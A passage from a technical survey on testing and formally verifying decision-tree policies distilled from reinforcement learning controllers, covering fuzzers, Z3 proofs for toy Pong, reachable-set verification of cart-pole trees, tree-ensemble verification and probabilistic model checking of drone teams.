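A *fuzzer* is a program that generates large numbers of test inputs, usually by making small changes to earlier ones. For a control policy, a typical fuzzer works like this:

1. Run the policy from a collection of starts.
2. Pick one of them, favouring starts that led to a low reward or to unfamiliar behaviour.
3. Change it slightly and run the policy again.
4. Report the new start if the run fails. Otherwise, add it to the collection if the run came closer to failing or did something new.

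Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing on three networks: one that drove an underpowered car up a hill, one that walked on two legs over rough ground, and one that drove in city traffic. Random testing beat several of the fuzzers on the simple hill task. Guiding the search mattered more in the harder environments. MDPFuzz, which completes many runs quickly, found the most failures, but they tended to resemble one another. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it looks like earlier ones, found a greater variety.

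The comparison also excludes impossible tests by counting a failure only if another policy, trained separately, completes the task from the same start. This rule is conservative, because it also discards real faults that both policies share.

Before any fuzzing, the three networks failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random runs. The depth-10 cart-pole tree fails about 90,000 times less often than the best network, so the comparison is weak evidence of which fuzzer, if any, would find the tree's 12 bad starts. A fuzzer uses near misses to guide its search. For the cart-pole, a natural score is the largest angle the pole reaches during a run, but this score can be a poor guide with a tree, because a slightly different start may fall on the other side of a threshold, trigger another series of rules, and end quite differently.

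*Search-based testing* is the broader term for methods that use a score to guide the search towards failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues' method uses a genetic algorithm to create new test runs from old ones, and scores them with a model that predicts failure from the sequence of states. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), the method simplifies that sequence using the network's Q-values. A tree has no Q-values, but the sequence of leaf rules applied during a run could serve the same purpose, and would also show which rules preceded a failure.

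*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses rules to guide the search in another way. It extracts if-then rules from a network, extends them to related situations, and forces the policy to obey the extended rules during test runs. If the policy does better under such a rule, its own decisions in the situations the rule covers were probably poor. The user specifies how situations are related. For the cart, an obvious relation is left-right symmetry, since mirroring the state should mirror the push. Mirroring rule 2 of the five-node tree gives its missing counterpart: if θ < 0.014 and ω ≥ 0.201, push right. Running the tree with and without this rule from the same starting states would show whether its absence does any harm.

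Start states from which a tree fails are worth keeping, because the next tree may fail from them too. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs many policies on the same tests and keeps the tests that are hard for most of them. Such a suite is useful in distillation because every change to the depth or the data produces a new tree to test.

If a fuzzer finds no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the fuzzer didn't draw from the usual distribution of starting states. Pranger and colleagues similarly argue that passed tests in search-based methods give no assurance of safety without a measure of how much of the state space the tests cover. A sensible plan is to divide the test runs between guided search, to look for failures, and separate random runs, to bound the failure rate if neither finds any.

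### A power-grid tree fitted to stressed states

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, used critical states earlier in the process, to choose the data for the tree. Their controller manages a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. It relieves overloaded lines by choosing among 219 actions that switch the connections inside substations and so redirect the current. It can't change supply or demand. An episode lasts up to three weeks (6,048 five-minute steps) and ends early if the grid collapses.

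One power-grid study measured how critical a state is by line *loading*, the flow through a line divided by its limit. While the teacher network ran the grid, the study recorded only states in which at least one line's loading was above 0.85. The controller starts to intervene at about 0.9, so the data include states approaching that threshold as well as states beyond it. This filter needs no value function, and grid operators can understand it.

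For each recorded state, they drew three actions from the teacher's action probabilities and used all three as labels, even when the actions differed. They fitted a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18, and a random forest of 100 larger trees. In new states, the single tree chose the teacher's most probable action 78.3% of the time and one of the teacher's three most probable actions 99.9% of the time. The forest matched the teacher's most probable action in only 63.3% of states.

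The tree's agreement with the teacher is less impressive because two actions dominate the data. In a printout of the tree's top levels, a single node covers 89.6% of the samples and is labeled with one of those two actions.

They then ran every controller in 100 episodes that had played no part in training:

| Controller | Episodes that lasted one week | Episodes that lasted all three weeks | Mean reward |
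|---|---|---|---|
| No action at all | 26 | 3 | 1,821 |
| Teacher | 72 | 37 | 4,530 |
| Tree | 85 | 59 | 5,584 |
| Forest | 85 | 59 | 5,581 |

The tree performed clearly better than its teacher, although their decisions differed in more than a fifth of the test states. The forest's decisions differed from the teacher's more often, yet it performed just as well, so fidelity again predicted performance poorly.

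Dmitruka and Freivalds give several possible reasons for the improvement. The teacher's training was incomplete, and it still chose actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The filter may also have kept the tree from wasting branches on calm periods. The results don't separate these explanations. Separating them would require testing both a teacher that always picks its most probable action and a tree fitted to unfiltered data.

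With the tree in control, the grid still collapsed in 41 of 100 episodes, 15 of them within the first week. Failures this common can be found without a special search, but it helps to know which ones were avoidable. In one episode, all the controllers failed at about the same time, so perhaps none of the available actions could have saved the grid. In another, the grid collapsed at around step 500 without a controller, at 3,700 with the teacher, and at 4,800 with the tree.

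In a third episode, the tree kept the grid running for all three weeks, which counts as a complete success, but it briefly loaded one line to more than 1.2 times its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, and this one does not show up in the reward or the number of completed episodes. A requirement on the highest loading in each run would have caught it.

The tree also bases its decisions on different information than the teacher does. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much each controller's choices changed. The teacher depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded, particularly line 11, while the tree depended most on how the substations were connected, above all on which of two bars a certain element was attached to. By the tree's internal measure, 14 of its 20 most important inputs describe connections and two describe line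 loading.

Operators think about switching in terms of connections too, so these rules may be easier for them to check. But the same connections can occur on a mild night and during a heatwave, and a rule that barely depends on loading will give the same action in both cases. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such rules may generalise poorly. A direct test would be to hold the connections fixed, raise demand step by step, and check whether the tree changes its action before a line overloads.

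## Proving that the rules keep a known system safe

Even after 100 million successful runs, nobody knows whether the depth-9 cart-pole tree that König and colleagues tested is safe, because the start region contains infinitely many starts that no run has tried. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the general point that testing alone can't rule out such failures. A proof can, because it covers every start at once. It needs five things:

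- the tree
- a model of the system, meaning equations that give the next state for any state and action
- a set of start states
- a requirement
- a *horizon*, the number of steps that the proof covers, which may be unlimited

The proof holds only for this combination of rules, equations and starting states. If the real pole is longer than the one in the equations, or the cart starts outside the set, the proof does not apply. Such a proof also requires equations for the system. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they could compute the robustness margins of their Pong tree but could not prove that it never loses. They wrote a toy version of the game so that they could prove this property there.

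### One bounce of toy Pong

In the toy game, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle 8 units long moves along the bottom. The ball rebounds from the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity (two numbers each) and the paddle's position (one number). At each step, the tree moves the paddle left or right or keeps it still.

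The tree should never lose, however long the game lasts. Bastani and colleagues prove this by checking a single bounce. They show that a ball in the upper half of the screen is always back in the upper half within 40 steps, and the same result then applies to each later bounce. A missed ball never comes back, so the result rules out a miss. The limit is 40 steps because the slowest ball they allow moves one unit vertically per step, so it needs 20 steps to fall the height of the screen and 20 to climb back.

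They turn the claim into a question for a solver as follows.

1. Divide the state space into pieces S₁, S₂ and so on. Inside a leaf's box the paddle's move is fixed, and away from the walls the ball travels in a straight line. In each piece Sᵢ, the next state is therefore a linear function of the current one, βᵢᵀs.
2. Make 41 copies of the state, s₀ to s₄₀, one for each moment. With five numbers each, this gives 205 unknowns.
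3. Link each copy to the one before. For every piece Sᵢ, if sₜ₋₁ lies in Sᵢ, then sₜ must equal βᵢᵀsₜ₋₁.
4. Add the opposite of the claim: s₀ is in the upper half, and none of s₁ to s₄₀ is.
5. Ask the solver Z3 for 205 numbers that satisfy all of these conditions.

With Y₀ for the upper half of the screen, and t running from 1 to 40, the conditions are

s₀ ∈ Y₀ ∧ ⋀ₜ ⋀ᵢ (sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ ⇒ sₜ = βᵢᵀsₜ₋₁) ∧ ⋀ₜ (sₜ ∉ Y₀),

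where ∧ and ⋀ mean "and". Any solution is a complete run in which the tree loses. If no solution exists, the tree can't lose.

The original formula has "or" between the pieces in step 3, which must be a mistake. A state lies in only one piece, so the conditions for all the other pieces hold automatically. With "or", any one of those conditions would be enough, and the formula would let the ball jump anywhere.

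Z3 picks a piece for each step and checks whether the resulting linear conditions contradict each other, rather than trying numbers one at a time. A single contradiction can eliminate many combinations of pieces, each of which covers infinitely many starting states.

VIPER had extracted a 31-node tree for this game that played perfectly in its test games, which last up to 250 steps. Z3 found a run in which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

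Bastani and colleagues found two ways to remove the failure. Using the counterexample, they identified a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, so they added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Alternatively, they left the tree unchanged and made the paddle one unit longer. After either change, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained. Every check took less than five seconds.

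Rerunning the whole proof was necessary because a new test at the top overrides all the rules below it in its region and could have caused a failure elsewhere. Lengthening the paddle, by contrast, leaves the poor action in place but makes it harmless. Engineers can do this only if they can still change the machine.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

The same method proves less about the cart. Bastani and colleagues trained a controller to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, and a tree with a single test scored the full 200 points. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays within a set angle for the first ten steps, starting from any state whose four values are all between −0.05 and 0.05.

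The proof for the cart is limited in two ways. First, it covers only ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at the usual 0.02 seconds per step, because Bastani and colleagues had no equivalent of the single bounce for the cart. Second, they replaced the sines and cosines in the true equations with a linear approximation. It is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but they put no bound on the error, so strictly speaking the proof applies to the linear model and not to the cart. They suggest enclosing the true equations between upper and lower piecewise-linear bounds, which would fix this.

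A ten-step proof can rule out a controller that only pushes left. If the pole starts out leaning right by 0.05 radians, then under the equations of the standard task it passes the 12-degree limit after about eight steps.

A ten-step proof rules out little more than hopeless controllers. König and colleagues' verifier proves the first ten steps safe for all six high-scoring trees in their audit, but at least two of those trees fail before step 200.

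### A pole that comes to rest

Keeping the pole up and bringing the system to rest are different requirements, and the cart-pole trees with perfect scores met only the first. They could not meet the second because the controller can only push at full force, so it must push even when the cart is still and the pole is upright.

Bastani and colleagues therefore changed both the teacher and the actions. The new teacher was an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes the force from the system's equations and guarantees stability near the goal. They extracted from it a three-node tree whose leaves contain linear formulas for the force instead of fixed pushes.

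To prove stability, they looked for a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number E(s) to every state. E(s) must be zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and fall whenever the system moves. It is like the height of a marble settling in a bowl. If the height keeps falling until it reaches zero, the marble must end up at the bottom, so the proof doesn't have to trace the marble's path and needs no horizon.

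The proof uses E(s) = sᵀPs, a weighted sum of squares and products of the four state variables. An optimisation program finds the weights P and the largest level ρ for which E falls everywhere in the region E(s) ≤ ρ. This took 3.9 seconds, with a fifth-degree polynomial in place of the true equations. The region contains every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. These states form a box with about 13% of the volume of the usual start region. A method that checks the state space piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region 10¹⁵ times smaller.

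The method computes the region as if the formula of the leaf at the goal applied everywhere, then keeps the part inside that leaf's box. But a run that starts in this part could leave the box on its way to the goal, and another leaf's formula would take over. It would be safer to choose ρ small enough for the whole region to fit inside the box. Since E only falls during a run, no run that starts in the region could then leave the box.

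### Following a whole set of states

A different approach dispenses with the large formula and computes the *reachable set*, all the states that the closed loop can enter from the start states. For most systems nobody can compute this set exactly. The usual substitute is an *over-approximation*, a set that certainly contains the reachable set but may also contain states that never occur. Schilling and colleagues compute one for decision trees like this:

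1. Begin with the set of all start states.
2. Pass the set down the tree. If all of it lies on one side of a test, follow that branch. Otherwise, cut it at the threshold and send each part down its own branch.
3. Each part arrives at a leaf. Apply the leaf's action for one control period, and compute a set that contains every state during the period and another that contains every state at its end.
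4. If any state during the period might be unsafe, stop without a proof.
5. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the sets from the end of the period.

In the five-node cart-pole tree, suppose the angle θ and the angular velocity ω both start between −0.05 and 0.05. The threshold at θ = −0.014 splits this set in two. The tree pushes the cart left in the left part and right in the right part, where ω is always well above −0.201. By the equations in the paper's appendix, the push to the right lowers ω by about 0.16, so in the right part ω now runs from about −0.21 to −0.10, while θ drops slightly, to between −0.017 and 0.049. This new set overlaps the boxes of all three leaf rules, so the next pass has to split it again.

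If every pass cut every set into three, there would be 3²⁵ sets after 25 control periods, or about 850 billion. In practice, most sets usually follow a single branch. A set that straddles two leaves with the same action also needs no cut.

Cutting is also the main source of error. The tool stores each set as a *Taylor model* (a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error), which can follow curved shapes closely. A curved shape is hard to cut, so the tool first encloses it in a box and cuts the box. The box includes states outside the original set, which lead to more extra states in later periods.

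Schilling and colleagues also tried JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, on the same problems. On the cart-pole, it got stuck in the fifth of 25 control periods because it couldn't use the tree's structure.

### What the set method proved

The times below come from the paper's table and are averages over ten runs on a laptop. The paper's text gives longer times for three systems: 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor, 40 seconds for the cart-pole and 16 seconds for the mountain car.

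| System | Nodes in the tree | Time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 177 | 84 s | stays in its corridor and reaches the end within 30 control periods |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 s | pole stays within 0.06 radians of vertical, without a time limit |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 101 s | free end of a two-link arm swings up to the goal height |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 113 s | the same |
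| Mountain car | 9 | 7 s | reaches the top of the hill within 132 steps |

A tree's size is a poor predictor of how long its proof takes. The mountain-car tree and the second acrobot tree both have nine nodes, but one proof took 16 times as long as the other. According to Schilling and colleagues, the time depends mainly on how often the sets straddle a threshold.

Some of the start sets are small. The acrobot starts either from one exact state or from a square with sides of 0.001 radians. The mountain car starts between −0.505 and −0.445, which is 30% of the range that König and colleagues use for a version of the task with continuous engine power. Schilling and colleagues also tried to verify the cart-pole with the pole hanging down at the start, but couldn't.

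Other researchers had already verified the neural network that the quadrotor tree imitates, but they had to split the start set into 16 parts, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes. The tree needed no split, and verifying it took minutes in total, by either figure.

### Between readings and beyond the horizon

A controller reads the state only at intervals, and a check at those moments can miss what happens in between. Suppose a drone is climbing at one metre per second when its controller takes a reading and cuts the thrust. Gravity stops the climb after a tenth of a second and pulls the drone back down. If the next reading comes 0.2 seconds after the first, it shows the drone at nearly the same height, although the drone rose five centimetres in between. If the ceiling were only three centimetres above the drone at the first reading, the drone would hit it and neither reading would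 show the collision. This is why step 3 computes a set for the whole period, not just its end. The formula for toy Pong describes the system only at its discrete steps and has no such set.

The procedure can also prove safety for unlimited time. If all the sets at the start of a control period lie inside sets that the tool has already explored, the system cannot reach any new states. This is called a *fixpoint*. Testing whether one curved set lies inside several others is hard, so the tool tests only boxes, which it has right after each cut. The test also requires a system whose behaviour does not depend on time, which excludes the quadrotor.

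For the cart-pole, the tool computed the sets for half a second and found a fixpoint for only the angle and angular velocity. Those two variables are enough to prove that the pole stays up forever, because the tree never tests the cart's position or velocity and the pole's motion doesn't depend on them. The fixpoint doesn't limit where the cart goes.

### Why no method can settle every case

The cart-pole proof was possible because a fixpoint happened to exist and the tool found it. Schilling and colleagues prove that the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can decide, for every tree and every system, whether an unlimited run stays safe. This is true even of simple systems in which each action just adds a fixed amount to each state variable.

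This is because such a system can run computer programs. It needs only three state variables: two counters and the number of the current line. The tests near the root find the current line, and the leaf's action carries out the instruction. Suppose line 4 is "if counter 1 is zero, go to line 9". The tree tests counter 1, and one leaf adds 5 to the line number if the counter is zero, while the other adds 1 if it is not. A machine with two counters can run any program, so an algorithm that could always determine whether the closed loop reaches a given state could also determine whether any program reaches its last line and stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

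With a limited horizon, the problem for these simple systems becomes decidable but *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The problem belongs to this class because a program can follow one run of the closed loop at a time and remember only the current state and a step counter. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving them all. For systems with curved dynamics, the problem can be undecidable even with a limited horizon.

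These are worst-case results. They mean that any verification tool will sometimes run out of time or memory or stop without an answer, but not that this will happen on a particular tree.

### Boxes, zonotopes and false alarms

The verifier in *VESPA* also follows sets of states through the tree, but only from one step to the next. It can store each set as a box or a *zonotope*, and each representation is exact for one operation.

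Suppose a position x and a velocity v both lie between 0 and 1. After one time unit, the new position is x + v, and the possible states form a slanted parallelogram. The smallest box around it runs from 0 to 2 in position and from 0 to 1 in velocity, and has twice the area. The box includes the state with position 2 and velocity 0, which can't occur because only an object with velocity 1 gets that far. If that state is unsafe, a verifier that uses boxes reports a violation even though the system is safe.

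A zonotope is a set defined by a centre point and a list of directions, where the state may move a limited distance either way along each direction. The parallelogram is a zonotope, so a zonotope would represent it exactly. But cutting a zonotope at a threshold usually leaves a shape that is no longer a zonotope, and the verifier has to enclose it in a larger one. A box cannot represent the parallelogram exactly, but cutting a box at a threshold gives two boxes.

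König and colleagues used boxes for the cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often and so cause many cuts. They used zonotopes for the mountain car, where position and velocity strongly affect each other.

With either shape, a verdict of "safe" is a proof, because the computed sets include every state that can occur and contain no unsafe states. The verifier rounds every bound outwards so that rounding errors can't invalidate the result. A verdict of "unsafe" means only that some computed set contains an unsafe state, which the system may never reach.

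This happens more often on one of the two tasks than on the other. For six mountain-car trees, the verifier failed to prove 2,737 small start intervals safe, and simulation found a real failure in 98.6% of them.

Reported violations are less reliable on the cart-pole. König and colleagues report that one step typically makes a box at most 0.02% too wide, but they measured this against the smallest box around the true set, so the figure leaves out the empty corners that caused the false alarm in the example. In a further test in their appendix, they took the part of the start region that led to the first reported violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes, and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the small boxes were safe at the step where the verifier had reported the violation. Those first alarms were therefore false, though a real failure might still come later.

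Smaller start boxes give better proofs, but there are more of them to process, and the verifier already runs short of memory. Every cut adds a set. To limit the number of sets, the verifier drops duplicates and any set that lies inside another with the same action, which loses no states. It never merges two sets into a larger one, because that would add states that can't occur, even though it would save more memory. For 13 of the cart-pole training runs, the verifier ran out of memory before reaching any verdict, and it proved no cart-pole tree safe for the full 200 steps.

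### Why one cart-pole tree passed and others did not

One group thus proved that a cart-pole tree balances the pole forever, while the other couldn't prove any cart-pole tree safe for even 200 steps and found real failures in 20 of 21 trees from VIPER. The two results don't conflict, because almost every ingredient of the proofs differs:

| | Schilling and colleagues | König and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
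| Requirement | angle within 0.06 radians | angle within 0.2094 radians and cart within 2.4 units of the centre |
| Horizon | unlimited | 200 steps |
| Start set | all four numbers within 0.05 of zero, plus a second set with faster swings | all four numbers within 0.05 of zero |
| Dynamics | continuous time | separate steps |
| Trees | one tree with three leaves, pruned by hand | 21 VIPER trees with up to 128 leaves, and policies trained without a teacher |

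The paper's text gives the angle limit as 0.06 degrees, but this must be a mistake for radians. The start set includes angles up to 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, so some starting states would break a limit of 0.06 degrees before the first push. In radians, the limit is about 3.4 degrees, which is much stricter than the 12 degrees in the other study.

The cart's position is probably the most important difference. The earlier estimate of how a leaning pole makes the cart drift implies that an average lean of 0.031 radians, only about half of what the stricter angle limit allows, is enough to take the cart 2.4 units from the centre in 200 steps, or four seconds. A tree could therefore meet Schilling and colleagues' condition forever and still let the cart leave the track within the 200 steps that König and colleagues check. It is unknown whether the five-node tree does this, and unclear how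 many of the 20 failing trees failed because the cart left the track and how many because the pole fell.

The unlimited proof relied on the tree ignoring the cart's position and velocity, which let the tool look for a fixpoint in two variables instead of four. A tree that reliably keeps the cart on the track probably has to test position, velocity or both, so this shortcut would not work for it.

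The equations may differ too. In the equations printed in the appendix of Schilling and colleagues, a push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.16 radians per second in one control period, roughly half the 0.3 of the standard task. If the tool uses the equations as printed, its pole is easier to balance. If the difference is only a misprint, the tool's dynamics are closer to the standard task's than they appear. Running the *VESPA* verifier on the five-node tree, with the cart's position included, would avoid all of these differences.

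### Policies made of many trees

A policy can also be a tree ensemble, in which every tree scores each action and the policy takes the action with the highest total. Cutting sets at thresholds works badly here because the number of leaf combinations grows quickly. Two newer methods group states in other ways.

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) group states by which of a few yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, they satisfy. For each pair of groups, a solver then determines whether the policy can move the system from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of such moves leads from a start group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

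A made-up warehouse shows how this works. It starts with six free racks and is unsafe when none are free. The policy stores a part if exactly one rack is free or if at least three are, and otherwise ships a part, which frees a rack. If states are grouped only by the question "is any rack free?", all the safe states fall into one group. That group includes the state with one free rack, where the policy fills the last rack, so the grouping creates a spurious path to the unsafe state. The real system can't follow this path, because the policy always ships when two racks are free and so never gets down to one. Adding the question "are at least two racks free?" separates the state with one free rack from the states the system can reach, and the proof succeeds. The method adds such questions automatically until it finds either a proof or a real counterexample.

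One of the actual test problems, from Airbus, is similar. Parts arrive by transport plane, wait in racks and leave for the factory in a different order. Other problems include stacking blocks and steering a small robot. Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, which was at least ten times as fast as the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems. For tasks with whole-number states, all but one of the ensembles were faster to verify than the neural networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude. In some cases, the proof for the ensemble took seconds, while the attempt on the network was unfinished after 12 hours.

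Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, return to following sets of states, but only for systems whose variables are whole numbers within fixed limits. They write each number in binary and store a set of states as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits in which identical parts appear only once. A small diagram can describe a very large set exactly, so the method raises no false alarms. At each step, the search divides the current states according to the action the policy chooses, computes all their successors, and checks for unsafe ones. It stops at a fixpoint, when a step adds no new states.

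Translating the whole ensemble into diagrams beforehand often took longer than the search. The best version therefore works out the policy's decisions only for states the search reaches. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, it settled 27 of 30 policies, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction. It was much faster on some of the harder problems, taking 12 seconds instead of 2,118 for one block-stacking policy and 2 seconds instead of 1,075 for an unsafe transport policy.

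The slower versions, which translate the whole ensemble first, settled two policies that neither of these methods could. Only one of the 30 policies remains unsettled, a block-stacking policy with 20 trees of depth 8. Schubert and Höller showed that it reaches no unsafe state within the first 28 steps.

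## Verifying random systems, and whether a result for the tree holds for the network

Most of the proofs so far assume that the current state and action determine the next state. Wind or a lost radio message breaks this assumption, and a strong enough gust can make any policy fail. Requirements for such systems usually limit how often failures may happen, so a proof has to compute the probability of failure.

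### From a tree to a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. In an environment with random events, the probability of moving between states also depends on the action. A tree specifies one action for each state, so the tree and a model of its environment form a Markov chain. *Probabilistic model checking* computes the probability of a bad event in this chain.

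Suppose two drones are either apart or close, and the mission ends when they finish or collide. When they are apart, the tree flies on. One step later they are still apart with probability 0.7, close with probability 0.1, and finished with probability 0.2. When they are close, the tree turns away, after which they are apart with probability 0.99 and have collided with probability 0.01. If x is the probability of an eventual collision from "apart", and y is the same from "close", then

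x = 0.7x + 0.1y

y = 0.99x + 0.01

The solution is x ≈ 0.5% and y ≈ 1.5%. If the tree's rule for close drones were to fly on, and this caused a collision 5% of the time, x would rise to 2.4%. Changing one rule changes only one equation but can change the solution for every state.

Real models have one equation per state, and often millions of states. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that the model checker Storm solves these equations numerically for the whole chain. The result therefore has a small numerical error but no sampling error. Storm can also compute the lowest collision probability that any policy could achieve. If that probability is above the limit, no tree can meet the requirement, and the problem is in the requirement or the machine.

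### Reading a requirement

A drone requirement might look like this:

P≤0.01 [◇ collision]

"Collision" labels all states in which two drones are in the same grid cell. The diamond means "at some point", here within a 200-step episode, and a square in its place would mean "at every step". P≤0.01 means that the probability must be at most 1%. The notation is called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL).

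The limit applies to the whole episode, so on average it allows ten episodes with a collision in every thousand. The formula also doesn't count a collision when two neighbouring drones swap cells in one step, because the label misses drones that pass through each other without ever being in the same cell.

### Drone teams on a grid

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) checked this requirement and 17 others. Their drones fly on a 20 by 20 grid and have up to 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within a distance of 8.

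They recorded 100,000 decisions of the trained networks and fitted a tree for each drone with CART. With the 14 numbers that a drone observes as inputs, the trees matched only 78.2% of the networks' held-out decisions. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, they matched 97.9%. These are the depth-15 trees mentioned earlier, with about 1,800 internal nodes each.

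A translator then turned the trees into input for PRISM, another probabilistic model checker. PRISM needs a finite number of states, so the translator has to rewrite every test in a tree as a test on whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. Features that depend on the past, such as how varied the last five moves were, need extra variables to store that past.

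The drones' environment is deterministic, so the probabilities come from random starting positions and from randomness deliberately added to the tree's actions. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability equal to that action's accuracy on held-out data (94% on average over the leaves), and otherwise takes a random action. Without this added randomness, the collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25%.

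The table shows the main results for five drones. The last column comes from 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks in control.

| Event | Required probability | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones block each other (deadlock) | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
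| All drones stay connected by radio | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets | at least 50% | **43.8%** | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | **68.8%** | – |

Farooq and Iqbal report that the trees meet 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety, and fail the two in bold. But by their own definitions, the trees meet at most 15. They count as met a requirement that the team capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%. There are only three targets, so this means capturing all of them, which has a probability of 43.8%. The networks' reported success rate of 73.8% also seems inconsistent with the 48.2% in the table, since mission success means capturing all targets.

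The network did slightly better than the tree in all six comparisons. The safety differences were at most 0.6 percentage points, though each was larger than its stated margin of error.

### Adding up pairs of drones

A model of five drones at once would have far too many states, so Farooq and Iqbal check two at a time. A collision always involves two drones, so the probability of any collision is at most the sum over all pairs:

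P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

This is called the *union bound*. It holds however the pairs influence each other, and it overestimates only when several pairs collide in the same episode. With three drones, where the whole team could still be checked, the sum was 0.12% and the exact result was 0.10%. With seven drones and 21 pairs, the sum was 0.41%, compared with 0.38% in simulation. The sum grows quickly with team size. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% each the sum is 1.35%, which exceeds the limit even though every pair is far below it.

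The bound is only as reliable as the probabilities for each pair, which also depend on the other drones because every drone reacts to its neighbours' positions and messages. Farooq and Iqbal replace those neighbours with a random process. They recorded 1,000 further episodes, sorted the situations into 48 types by region, number of neighbours and distance, and counted what drones did next in each type. Half of the types that occurred had fewer than about 87 samples, and near-collisions may well be among the rare ones.

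The paper puts the error from this step at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs, and concludes that the total stays well below the 1% limit. This is wrong because 1.68 points alone exceeds the limit, and adding the computed 0.41% gives a total of up to 2.09%. Even with five drones, which form ten pairs, the error could raise the total from 0.3% to 1.1%.

The real error is probably much smaller. The 0.08 points are how much the collision result changed in a test that halved the recorded data. This seems to be the change in the team's total, which wouldn't need to be multiplied by 21, and it is about twice the highest probability for any single pair. But the change from halving the data isn't an upper limit on the error, so the 1% limit remains unproved.

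Farooq and Iqbal suggest a better method, which replaces each estimated probability with an interval and has the model checker assume the worst value in it. They expect this to raise the collision bound for five drones to about 0.8%. But with 99% confidence intervals for 44 types of situation, the chance that every interval contains the true probability could be as low as 64% if the errors are independent. The intervals would have to be wider for the final bound to hold with 99% confidence.

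All these figures also assume that the drones start at uniformly random positions. The 0.3% is an average over those starts, so a rare formation could lead to a collision every time without changing the average much. Farooq and Iqbal say that their result doesn't cover drones that start in a cluster, near the boundary, or in positions chosen by an adversary. The uniform starts must also exclude shared cells, because five drones placed independently would share a cell about 2.5% of the time, which is already more than 0.3%. PRISM can repeat the check for other starting positions without a new tree.

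### What the tree's result says about the network

If the trees fly the drones, a proof about the trees applies directly, provided the model is right. This includes the model of the neighbours, which should be estimated from episodes in which trees also control the drones. But the trees capture all the targets less often than the networks do, so an operator may prefer to check the trees and deploy the networks. The proof is then evidence about the networks only if the two policies behave alike.

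To see how much it says, imagine running the tree and the network side by side from the same start and with the same random events. Until they first choose different actions, both runs go through exactly the same states. So if the network fails, either the tree fails too or the two have disagreed at least once. If p_T and p_N are the failure probabilities of the tree and the network, then

p_N ≤ p_T + P(at least one disagreement)

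The chance of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is the union bound again. With H steps and an average disagreement rate of ε,

p_N ≤ p_T + Hε

Farooq and Iqbal state this second bound and concede that it is useless for their numbers. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, it adds 4.2 to a probability that can't exceed 1. The bound is even weaker for a team, because a disagreement by any drone makes the two runs diverge. With five drones, it adds 21.

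The bound adds at most 0.5 percentage points over 200 steps only if a single drone's tree disagrees with its network in no more than 0.0025% of decisions, or one in 40,000. A held-out set of 20,000 decisions can't establish a rate that low, even if it contains no disagreements. By the rule of three, it would show only that the rate is below 0.015%, which still adds three percentage points to the bound.

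A program can agree with a model on every input in a sample and still differ from it on other inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a short program meant to reproduce how part of a language model chooses a closing quotation mark. The program agreed with the model on all the data used to fit or select it, but a solver found a three-character input on which the program chose a double quotation mark and the model chose a single one.

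### Counting runs instead of decisions

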